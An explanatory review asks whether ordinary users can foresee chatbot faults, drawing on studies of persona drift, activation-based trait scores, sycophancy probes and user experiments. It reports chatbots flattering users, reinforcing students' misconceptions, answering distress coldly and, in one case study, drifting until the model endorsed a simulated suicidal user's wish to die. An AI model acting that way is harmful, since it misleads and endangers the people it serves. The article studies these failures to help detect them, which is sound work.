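# Can ordinary users learn to anticipate a chatbot's harmful behaviour? Evidence on practice, feedback, calibration training and visual displays

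## What does it mean to anticipate a chatbot's negative behaviour?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that writes by predicting what text should come next. Companies train that model further to behave as a helpful, polite assistant, but a chatbot may still flatter its user, turn hostile or romantic, respond coldly to distress, or state a falsehood confidently. Users have often helped shape the chatbots they talk to. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, hosts tens of millions of characters that its users created. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether lay users, meaning people who use or configure a chatbot without training in machine learning,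 can learn to anticipate its negative behaviour.

Suppose Ruth sets up a companion chatbot and types "Be a warm, supportive friend" into its settings. That line is the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role and manner before the conversation starts. Each message she sends and the chatbot's reply make one turn. In the first turn she asks for help planning her week and gets a sensible list. In the fourth she mentions that she might quit her job to open a bakery, and the chatbot asks about her savings. In the ninth she says that her sister thinks the plan is reckless, and the chatbot replies that her sister has never understood Ruth's gift. Ruth never changed the system prompt or asked for flattery. The chatbot's shift towards flattery is an example of drift, a change in a model's behaviour over the turns of a conversation, away from how it began or how its designer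 wanted it to behave.

### Which behaviour counts as negative

Ruth's chatbot slid into sycophancy, which means excessive agreement or flattery. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, warn that even an innocent-sounding instruction like "be supportive" can cause this, and that asking for an "edgy" character can lead to toxicity, such as abuse or the promotion of violence. Whether a romantic tone is a fault depends partly on the setting. It is a fault when the user doesn't want it or when it feeds an unhealthy dependence, but not in a love story that both parties have agreed to write together.

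Coldness towards a distressed user is harder to recognise, because the content of a cold reply may be correct. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A user had come to rely on an AI conversation as an emotional anchor while neglecting sleep and food. The model called this a warning sign and attributed its own apparent insight to pattern matching. When the user took this directness for empathy, the model replied that belief in a conscious AI is a known risk. Each of these statements is defensible, but the study counts the exchange as part of a recurring pattern of safety without warmth.

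A kind tone doesn't make a chatbot safe either. Liao and colleagues had a language model play people in a suicidal crisis in 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with publicly available chatbots. A second model marked any harmful or protective behaviour in each reply, and a single reply could receive both marks. Character.AI and Replika, which are designed for companionship, averaged 15.1 harmful marks per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots. Within the general-purpose group, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about two or fewer, while Grok 4.3 did roughly as badly as the companion apps.

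Unlike the other faults, such as excessive flattery, a confident falsehood can be checked by looking up the answer. Evidence that people can learn to spot factual errors may therefore not fully apply to sycophancy or coldness.

### How chatbots drift

The most detailed study of drift is *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, models whose inner workings outsiders can inspect. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it produces a reply. They then subtracted the average activations across these characters from the model's average activations in its normal assistant role. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they named the Assistant Axis.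 A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its trained default character.

Lu and colleagues applied this measure to four kinds of conversation in which other AI models played the user, running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed within their normal range, with slight drift, when helping with coding and writing. But they moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations, where the user worked through emotional problems, and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. This happened with all three tested models, regardless of which of three AI systems played the user.

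The models moved away from their default when users made emotional disclosures, pressed them to reflect on their own nature or asked for a particular authorial voice. They stayed near it when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. The content of the latest user message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. The word "drift" is therefore slightly misleading, because the models were responding to each user message more than they were moving away from their default at a steady rate. This is fairly good news for anticipation, since users can see their own messages even though they cannot see activations.

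A model can move away from its default character without becoming harmful. To test how distance from the default relates to harm, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a character in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The model complied more often when the character was further from the assistant end of the axis, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were at similar distances, but the demon was more dangerous. In that test an instruction moved the model out of character, whereas in Ruth's case the conversation did. The evidence on harm that develops through ordinary conversation is a handful of case studies. In one of them, Llama began cautiously with a simulated user in distress, later claimed a special bond, and ended by endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while holding the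 activations within their normal range, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is some evidence that the shift along the axis helped cause the harmful reply.

All the users in the multi-turn comparison were simulated, and none of the three models was at the frontier even when the paper appeared. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models still have the problem. The researchers took snapshots of long programming sessions and, at each point, asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Seventeen answered in a noticeably less assistant-like manner after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. In an extension from September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted strongly, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell in between. The study measured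 manner, not harm, and the size of the effect depended on which AI system did the scoring. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model in character, probably because the two teams measured different things over very different lengths, 15 turns in one case and more than a thousand in the other.

Studies also disagree about when drift begins. Ding and colleagues found it at their earliest checkpoint, with no build-up afterwards. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated vulnerable users, found that mental-health risk typically accumulated over several turns. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of a spoken assistant for older adults, found a third pattern. Drift occurred in 160 of 449 sessions, and in conversations about physical wellness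 it rose from 3 per cent of the assistant's turns at the start to 38 per cent somewhat past the middle. A user who has learned to expect trouble at one point in a conversation will therefore be wrong about many chatbots.

Drift can also be harmless. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which, over 100 turns, chatbots instructed to be cold grew warmer and sarcastic ones grew milder, both moving back towards the model's default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, attention decay, in which the system prompt carries less weight relative to the text that follows it as the conversation lengthens. A user who wanted a stern coach would consider this change a failure, though it might relieve someone whose chatbot had started out hostile.

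### Foreseeing, noticing, self-knowledge and action

Anticipating a chatbot's behaviour means predicting it before it occurs. For example, Ruth might read her system prompt before sending the first message and think, "This will end up agreeing with whatever I say." She may still not notice the flattery when the chatbot later praises a plan she loves, while her neighbour might notice it at once without having predicted it. Experimenters seldom measure noticing as it happens. They usually ask for an evaluation, a judgement after the conversation of how the chatbot behaved, which depends on memory as well as alertness.

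Predicting a chatbot's behaviour is a different skill from knowing how good one's predictions are. Psychologists treat the second skill as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two aspects of it: a person's general level of confidence, which may be too high or too low for the quality of their judgements, and whether the person feels surer when right than when wrong. Someone who predicts a chatbot's behaviour badly can still test it first or ask for advice, but has no reason to do either if they feel certain. People may easily become overconfident in this way. In an experiment reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), people who chatted without any aid became more confident in their predictions but no more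 accurate.

Acting on the warning is a separate step. Ruth may foresee the flattery, notice it, judge her own reading of it correctly, and still carry on because the conversation is pleasant. In the 2025 experiment by Karny and colleagues, a preview of the chatbot's likely traits raised people's trust in it without changing how they revised their designs. People can also act without foresight. Someone who closes every companion app after fifteen minutes, or never makes a decision about money based only on what a chatbot says, has some protection without having predicted anything.

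Calibration, the accuracy term most likely to cause confusion in studies of these abilities, generally means agreement between what people state and what happens or what researchers measure. When people state probabilities, this agreement is judged over many cases. Suppose Ruth gives each of many conversations a 70 per cent chance of containing flattery. She is well calibrated if about seven in ten contain it. People are overconfident when they are surer than their record warrants, for instance when they feel 90 per cent certain of their answers but get only 60 per cent right. Good calibration alone can be nearly useless. If three chatbots in ten misbehave, a person who answers "30 per cent" for every chatbot is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't distinguish bad chatbots from good ones.

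In the MIT Media Lab experiments by Karny and colleagues, "calibration" has a narrower meaning: the accuracy of a person's trait ratings. Participants rated how strongly a chatbot would show, or had shown, traits such as empathy or toxicity. The researchers compared those ratings with internal scores, which measure how strongly each trait is present in the model's activations before it replies. Calibration here does not measure how confident the person felt.

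A coarser test is whether users can predict polarity, which is the side of a trait the model is on, such as toxic or respectful, regardless of strength. A user who expects a slightly respectful chatbot and gets a slightly toxic one has the polarity wrong, even though the numerical error is small. If a second user expects mild toxicity and the chatbot is extremely toxic, the polarity is right but the numerical error is large. The second user's prediction is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to give a teenager access to the chatbot.

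### Learning and being helped

People might get better at predicting a chatbot's behaviour in several ways, each with different lasting effects. One is practice, which means repetition. Ruth writes a system prompt, predicts how the chatbot will behave, chats with it, and then does the same with another chatbot. Nobody tells her whether she was right. She sees the replies, but if she mistook flattery for honest praise the first time, repeating the exercise does not correct her.

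Outcome feedback supplies that correction by showing people, after they make a judgement, whether it was right. Training teaches a method, perhaps by showing people which kinds of message tend to change a model's behaviour, or by having them compare their stated confidence with how often they were right. Because training often includes practice and feedback, it is hard to tell afterwards which part helped.

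Unlike all of these, a display can supply the answer at the moment of judgement. A static display shows internal scores computed once from the system prompt, and a live display updates them after every turn. If Ruth reads "sycophantic: high" off a chart and copies it onto a rating form, her accuracy improves at once, but she may have learned nothing. Karny and colleagues reject this reading of their 2026 results, arguing that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not copy a single value. That argument has some force against plain copying, but the experiment did not include a later session to test what participants could do without the chart.

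Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning by long-term retention or transfer to new tasks, and performance by what people do while they are still acquiring the skill. Either can improve without the other. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, argued that typical training procedures are far from optimal because trainers assume that whatever speeds up improvement during training also helps later on. Learners can make the same mistake, and Bjork (1999) warned that people may be fooled by how well they do during training. With chatbots this mistake would be serious, because a user who felt well trained would feel less need to check.

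A fair test of whether lay users learn to predict a chatbot's behaviour needs at least two sessions, with a different chatbot in the later one so that users can't rely on remembered answers. It also needs a comparison group that spends the same amount of time but gets no feedback, training or display. The test should measure whether users predict better in the later session than in the earlier one, and whether any improvement lasts after the experimenters remove the aid.

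## What is a user's prediction checked against?

To check whether Ruth correctly predicted how much her chatbot would flatter her, a researcher needs to know how much it did. The researcher can't look this up, so they have to choose a way to measure it, and that choice can determine whether a participant's prediction is scored as right or wrong.

The MIT team checked users' predictions against scores computed from inside the model. In their 2025 experiment, Karny and colleagues scored Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on eight traits. The 2026 experiment, also described in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), used the larger Llama-3.1-8B and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, roboticness and sophistication.

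### How activations become a score

The method comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) explain in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that researchers can build one from a plain-language description of the trait. The method is closely related to the one behind the Assistant Axis.

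For empathy, the MIT researchers had Anthropic's Claude write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model to respond with compassion, and the other told it to be detached and focus only on facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions that invite a warm or a cold answer, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 replies.

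Llama doesn't always follow such instructions, so a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed empathy. The researchers kept replies to compassionate prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to detached prompts only if they scored below 50. They averaged the activations within each group and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The result is the persona vector, *v*, a long list of numbers that gives the direction from typical detached replies to typical compassionate ones.

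To score a new prompt, the researchers take the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word), call them *a*, and measure how far they extend in the direction of *v*:

*s* = *a*·*v* / |*v*|²

To calculate *a*·*v*, multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. |*v*|² is *v*·*v*. For two-entry lists *v* = (3, 4) and *a* = (2, 1), the score would be (6 + 4) / 25 = 0.4. A positive score means the model is on the empathetic side, and a negative score means it is on the unempathetic side. One version of the 2026 paper instead gives cosine similarity, which divides *a*·*v* by both |*a*| and |*v*|. This changes the size of a score but not whether it is positive or negative.

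Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so the researchers had Claude write system prompts that push each trait to its extremes, recorded the highest and lowest scores, and used them to rescale each trait's scores to between -1 and 1. A toxicity score of 1 roughly matches the highest score in those trials, but a participant who moves a slider all the way to "toxic" may be imagining much worse behaviour.

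In the 2026 experiment, the software recomputed the scores after every user message, so a prediction could be checked against several different scores. The researchers checked each participant's prediction against the initial score, computed from the system prompt alone. They checked the later evaluation mainly against the average score over all turns, and also against the first and last scores. The choice of score matters a good deal; for example, one participant, P234, had an error of 0.83 against the average but 0.50 against the initial score.

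The initial score describes the model before anyone has spoken to it, which also limits what "anticipation" means in these results. A participant who reads a friendly system prompt and correctly predicts that the chatbot will be flattering people by the ninth turn gets no credit for that. The task tests whether people's reading of a system prompt matches the model's initial activations, and it doesn't cover how the chatbot's behaviour drifts during a conversation.

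### How the researchers validated the scores

In 2025, Karny and colleagues checked the scores by having Claude write 25 system prompts per trait, expressing the trait at set levels, and testing how closely the scores followed those levels. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with the requested level accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter prompts also produced stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

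The 2026 results look much better. Karny and colleagues used 100 three-sentence prompts per trait and report an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of about one point in ten. People and Claude therefore broadly agree on what a given level of empathy looks like in an instruction.

The figure of 0.90 is probably somewhat too high. Toxicity and sycophancy fell short at first, and passed after the researchers generated five times as many replies and switched to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1. The researchers also chose the layer of the network that gave the best average R², and drew half of the test questions from the set they had used to build the vectors. These are sensible ways to build an instrument, but they leave open how well it works on new material. Claude wrote both the original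 prompts and the test prompts, but this may matter less, because *PERSONA* (2026) reports that similar vectors remained effective when other language models wrote the contrasting prompts.

A more serious limitation is that the test compared scores with instructions. When a system prompt asks for a lot of empathy, the score may rise because Llama is about to reply kindly, or only because the prompt contains the request. In Ruth's conversation the behaviour changed while the instruction stayed the same, so a score that mostly followed instructions would be of little use to her. The three human raters' judgements can't show which explanation is right, because they read the system prompts and not the replies. A direct test would compare the scores with people's judgements of how harmful or cold the chatbot was in real conversations.

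The researchers did check whether the scores respond to conversation, using user messages that Claude wrote to draw out each trait. Messages aimed at empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 for an ordinary assistant and 0.69 for a role-playing character. Messages aimed at sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 and 0.14. Llama may have mostly not flattered the user, or the score may be poor at detecting flattery that arises in conversation. Finding out which would require reading the replies.

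### Do trait directions work on unfamiliar conversations?

Sycophancy can take different forms. Ruth's chatbot praised a risky plan, while another might give in when a user insists that seven times eight is 54. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a model represents these two forms in the same way. They used Llama-3.1-8B, the model from the 2026 experiment, and trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. They trained the first on conversations in which the model kept or gave up a correct answer under pressure, and the second on conversations in which it stayed neutral or endorsed the user's opinion.

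Each probe worked well on its own form of sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.91 for the factual probe and 0.92 for the opinion probe. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers tested each probe on the other form, the factual probe fell to 0.61 and the opinion probe to 0.70. The gap was much smaller in Google's Gemma 3 12B, and in Llama a probe trained on both forms did well on both. The single "sycophantic" score in the 2026 experiment might therefore detect Ruth's kind of flattery or largely miss it, depending on which kinds the experiment's 40 questions elicited.

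Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.2 3B, the smaller model from the 2025 experiment. They derived directions from characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser, then tested them on ten new datasets. The directions carried over to some extent, but the five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes trained on one did poorly on the other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more severe failure in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, where probes that separated true from false statements almost perfectly failed to detect sycophantic lying. Training on all the kinds of data together largely fixed the problem, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that a broader set of example replies would help the MIT scores too.

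The MIT scores also come from the last token before the reply, so they can't register sycophancy that develops while the model is writing. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Users in the test conversations suggested wrong answers to science questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. Duszenko found that the tendency to agree built up gradually during the reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B writes no such reasoning by default, so the problem may be smaller for that model.

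Vectors for the most harmful traits can also be the hardest to build, because safety training leads models to refuse to supply examples. When Zeng and colleagues tried to build a vector for "evil" in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to produce any evil replies, so they had nothing to average and had to use a vector from a version of the model with further training. Refusals also reduced the number of usable toxic replies in the MIT work. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) concludes that such vectors usefully summarise a model's representations but do not fully explain the mechanism behind a trait.

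### The kind chatbot with a negative empathy score

The dispute over what counts as the right answer is clearest in the case of P224, a participant in the 2026 experiment who chatted with the role-playing character about making friends and breaking into audiobook narration. P224 ignored the live scores on the screen, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded and know whether it was honest". P224 described the chatbot as very kind and gave it the highest empathy rating, 1, but its empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging -0.38 and falling to -0.64 on the sixth.

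Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant. They acknowledge that the replies seem supportive on the surface, but argue that information in the display would have corrected P224's judgement. On this reading, the chatbot was in an unempathetic state that the text didn't show, and it might treat P224 badly later even if it sounds kind now. Activations can contain information that isn't obvious from the words. In Duszenko's study, probes were better than text-only methods at spotting the sentences that most strongly committed a model to agreeing with the user.

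A second participant's judgement gives some support to the scores. P146 saw only a static display, which showed the chatbot as very mildly empathetic, but judged from the conversation that it was "incredibly robotic and uncaring". This agreed with the live empathy score, which P146 could not see and which had dropped to -0.65 after a question about retirement savings and stayed low.

P224 may instead have been right and the score wrong. Empathy in a chatbot is largely a matter of how it treats the person it is talking to, and P224 had read all of its replies. If those replies stayed kind throughout, it is hard to say what a hidden lack of empathy would mean. The instructions add to the confusion. Participants had to rate the "activation level" of each trait after observing the conversation, and someone without technical training would naturally take that to mean how the chatbot behaved.

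The empathy score might go wrong because of how the researchers built the vector. Its negative examples came from prompts that told the model to focus only on facts, so a friendly answer about getting started in audiobooks may resemble them simply because it is practical. P146's score fell after a question about savings, and another participant, P229, saw an average empathy score of -0.46 in a conversation about politics and retirement. If the score partly tracks whether the topic is emotional, that would explain all three cases, and P146's chatbot may have been both practical and cold. Three conversations are too few to establish this, particularly since the researchers picked them for their unusually high or low errors.

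The second reading seems more likely for P224, since even the researchers found the replies supportive on the surface. An easy test would be to have several people who haven't seen the scores read the transcript and rate the chatbot's empathy. If they also found it cold, P224 missed something visible. If they found it warm, researchers would need to validate the score another way, for example by showing that it predicts when the chatbot will turn cold later in the conversation.

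### Human raters, judge models and consequences

Independent raters are the obvious alternative to internal scores because they judge the behaviour that users see, but they can miss the same things users miss. A rater who enjoys the compliments in Ruth's conversation may not mark them as flattery, and raters may disagree about how much warmth is appropriate. Using several raters with written definitions reduces these problems, but it is slow and expensive across hundreds of conversations.

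Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge, which works fairly well in simple cases. When Lu and colleagues had a model label replies as harmful or not, its labels matched a human's on 91.6 per cent of 200 replies. Baez and colleagues used GPT-5 to label sycophancy, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 88 per cent of 100 examples. *BenSyc* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Bengali conversations, also reports strong agreement with human reviewers but warns that judge models remain imperfect on highly nuanced distinctions. Telling healthy support from flattery often requires such a distinction.

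A judge also needs to check for the right faults. *FIGS* (2026) had a judge mark two faults in 500 test conversations with each of eight models: sycophancy and failure to validate the user appropriately. Under normal conditions, 43.7 per cent of conversations failed only for sycophancy and 4.3 per cent only for validation. With a prompt that stressed facts, the first figure fell to 9.1 per cent but the second rose to 16.9. A judge that checked only for sycophancy would have recorded a large improvement and missed the conversations that failed only for validation.

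The MIT scores aren't fully independent of judge models either, because GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 selected the replies used to build the vectors. An error in how these models judge empathy can carry over into the activation-based scores, where it is harder to notice.

Later consequences, such as whether Ruth quits her job because of the chatbot's praise, matter most, but they are a poor measure for a short experiment. They may take months to appear, and they depend on Ruth's savings and her sister as much as on the chatbot. A flattering chatbot may also do no harm to someone who ignores it.

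Blind human ratings are the best available reference for traits that show in the text. Once a judge model has proved reliable on a trait, it can extend those ratings to larger samples. Researchers could then treat internal scores as forecasts and test them, as Lu and colleagues tested positions on the Assistant Axis against judged harm.

### How the calibration error can mislead

Even with a perfect yardstick, researchers need a way to turn six ratings into one measure of accuracy. Karny and colleagues use the root mean squared error. They subtract the score from the rating for each trait, square the six differences, average them and take the square root:

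calibration error = √[ ((rating₁ - score₁)² + … + (rating₆ - score₆)²) / 6 ]

An error of zero means a perfect match. Squaring the differences makes one big miss count for more than several small ones. P224's empathy rating, for example, was 1.38 away from the average score, so P224's error would have been 0.56 even with perfect ratings on the other five traits.

Suppose Ruth rates her chatbot as follows. The numbers are invented, and a positive number means that the trait is present.

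| Trait | Ruth's rating | Internal score | Squared difference | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.6 | -0.2 | 0.64 | wrong |
| Toxicity | -0.8 | -0.5 | 0.09 | right |
| Sycophancy | -0.4 | 0.3 | 0.49 | wrong |
| Romance | -0.5 | -0.4 | 0.01 | right |
| Roboticness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | right |
| Sophistication | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | right |

The squared differences add up to 1.31. Dividing by six gives 0.218, and the square root of that, Ruth's error, is 0.47. She has four of the six polarities right but has missed the flattery. If her neighbour knows nothing about the chatbot and rates every trait 0, the neighbour's error is 0.36, which is better than Ruth's. A third person who gets all six polarities right but puts every slider at an end of the scale has an error of 0.66. That is the worst of the three, even though only this person correctly predicted which faults to expect.

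A user who knows nothing about the chatbot but rates cautiously, near 0, can therefore get a better result than one who reads it correctly but rates too strongly. Participants without a display had average errors of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which could come from misreading the chatbot or from reading it well and using the ends of the scale. Rating everything 0 would give smaller errors than theirs in any conversation where the scores were mostly weak, but it would do badly where they were strong, as with P234's chatbot, which scored -0.74 or lower on sycophancy in 10 of 13 turns.

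A display could also reduce participants' errors just by showing them how large the scores usually are, even if they learned nothing about which direction a trait would go. A study could tell the difference by reporting the error from answering zero for every trait alongside the participants' errors, and by separately counting how often participants predicted the correct direction.

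## How well do people foresee or notice a chatbot's faults without help?

The closest thing to a direct test of foresight is a 2025 experiment by Karny and colleagues. They recruited 80 US adults through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and asked each to design a companion chatbot to give emotional support in difficult times. Participants wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters. Before seeing any replies, they predicted how the chatbot would behave on eight scales, each running from 0 to 10 between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and could rewrite the prompt at any time.

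### Predicting behaviour from a system prompt

The researchers compared these predictions with the model's internal scores. They treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits, which made sixteen, and dropped "toxic" because no prompt activated it. Participants misjudged eleven of the remaining fifteen, meaning their average prediction differed from the average score by more than chance would explain. The table groups the results by scale and gives Cohen's *d*, the average error divided by how much the errors varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

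| Scale | Overestimated | Underestimated | No clear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest / sycophantic | honest, 1.06 | sycophantic, 0.42 | |
| Funny / serious | funny, 1.04 | serious, 1.82 | |
| Casual / formal | casual, 1.06 | formal, 0.35 | |
| Encouraging / discouraging | encouraging, 1.19 | | discouraging |
| Factual / hallucinatory | factual, 0.98 | | hallucinatory |
| Empathetic / unempathetic | empathetic, 0.74 | | unempathetic |
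| Social / antisocial | antisocial, 0.23 | | social |
| Respectful / toxic | | respectful, 0.29 | (toxic not analysed) |

(For "respectful" the paper prints 0.17, but its own test statistic implies 0.29.)

"Eleven of fifteen" somewhat overstates the number of separate mistakes. Each person gave one answer per scale, so someone who overrated a chatbot's honesty automatically underrated its sycophancy, and three of the scales count twice for this reason. Still, all eight scales had an error on at least one side. A large *d* here also means that people erred consistently in the same direction, not necessarily that they erred by a lot.

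Karny and colleagues call the pattern an optimism bias, in which people overestimate good traits and underestimate bad ones. That fits honesty, empathy and sycophancy, but not "respectful", which people underestimated, or "antisocial", which they overestimated. Those two errors were small, though, and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for running fifteen tests. A simpler explanation is that people predicted what they had asked for. If Ruth has just typed "Be a warm, supportive friend", she will expect warmth, but her prompt gives her no reason to think of flattery. The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

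For all fifteen traits, participants who expected more of a trait tended to have written a prompt that scored higher on it. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so the predictions accounted for nearly half of the variation in the scores. Each participant designed only one chatbot at a time, so this doesn't show that one person could rank several chatbots correctly. The correlations suggest that people broadly understand which instructions make a model warmer or more formal, but participants were worse at judging how strong the effect would be.

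Some of the overestimation may come from the rating scale. It has only five steps between the midpoint and either end, and the researchers acknowledge that converting such coarse ratings may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended. Anyone who rated an ordinary prompt 9 out of 10 for honesty was also likely to overestimate, because only extreme prompts scored near the maximum of 1.

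Neither problem explains why people underrated sycophancy. Stretching the ratings away from the midpoint would make someone who expects a little flattery appear to expect a lot. At least some participants must therefore have expected honesty when the chatbot scored as sycophantic, or only slight flattery when it scored as strongly sycophantic. This is probably the study's most important result for anyone worried about companion chatbots, but it depends on the sycophancy score, which tracked the requested level only moderately well in that experiment.

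The study provides no evidence on whether people can foresee toxicity, because every participant was trying to build a kind companion and none of their prompts produced a toxic score. No participant asked for an "edgy" character and got an abusive one.

### What a preview of the scores changed

The experiment also tested a static display. After making their predictions, 42 participants saw a circular chart of their chatbot's internal scores, while the other 38 saw only a list of trait definitions. Participants rated the chart an average of 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again.

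The chart had no measurable effect on what participants built. Those who had it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 for those who did not, and the finished chatbots scored similarly on every trait. Both groups were also equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, including negative behaviour. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most reasonable prompts for a supportive companion give an acceptable result. Both groups rated their success in getting the character they wanted at about 6 out of 7, so participants may have seen nothing to fix.

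The chart could have helped one participant, who reported explicitly asking for truth and honesty, seeing on the chart that the model was not prioritising them, and then receiving false information from the chatbot. The chart can show an unwanted trait but not which words in the prompt to change. Another participant found small adjustments difficult because changing the prompt altered the whole character more than expected.

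People who had seen the chart ended with higher trust than those who had not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, *d* = 0.46). The paper says the chart increased trust, but the evidence for that is weak. The chart group started out slightly, though not significantly, more trusting, and its trust did not rise significantly more than the other group's. If the chart did raise trust, that would not be entirely good, because the chatbots were no better.

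More importantly, the researchers never asked participants to rate the traits again after seeing the chart. The experiment therefore measured how well people felt they could predict their chatbot's behaviour, but not whether the chart made their predictions more accurate.

### Noticing flattery during a conversation

The first session of the 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues gives little evidence that users who fail to foresee a chatbot's faults notice them once they start chatting. People's ratings were no closer to the internal scores after ten minutes of chatting, and were further off for the role-playing character. But those scores may not always reflect how the chatbot behaved. Other researchers have avoided this problem by building one chatbot to flatter and another not to, so they know which one flatters.

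In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who each had to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, with a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received notes on what the student had misunderstood. One usually corrected the misunderstandings, while the other was instructed to go along with them. Most students had taken an introductory course, so they knew a little more about machine learning than a lay user, but they were beginners at this kind of task.

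Students achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement in their program with the corrective chatbot, but only 5 per cent with the agreeable one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet when the researchers asked what differences they had noticed between the two, 12 of the 24 students said none. Five mentioned something unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything related to it, for instance that one chatbot had reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives.

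The students had noticed some of the consequences. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting other ideas and believed their program had improved more with it. But they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought they had done badly with the agreeable chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another assumed it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Even a student who correctly saw that the chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that their prompts might have been the reason. That was a reasonable suspicion, since wording does affect a chatbot's replies, and someone who has had one conversation can't rerun it with different questions.

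When the researchers showed an outside expert pairs of replies to the same mistaken question, the expert picked the agreeable chatbot as the more validating one about three-quarters of the time, though the sample was small. The expert was in a better position to see the difference because they knew the subject and could compare the replies directly, while the students used the chatbots one after the other, on different problems, and often didn't know the right answer.

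A group of 24 is small. Bo and colleagues also didn't tell the students to watch for anything, so the result covers only what people notice unprompted, and people who had been warned might do better. Students who used chatbots more often or knew the subject better weren't clearly more likely to notice the sycophancy. The agreeable chatbot did less harm to frequent users on one measure, which weighted the correctness of users' beliefs by their confidence, but the study found no clear difference between frequent and less frequent users in the chatbot's effect on the number of correct beliefs.

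### Flattery in personal advice

A much larger study looked at the kind of conversation Ruth had. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read one reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

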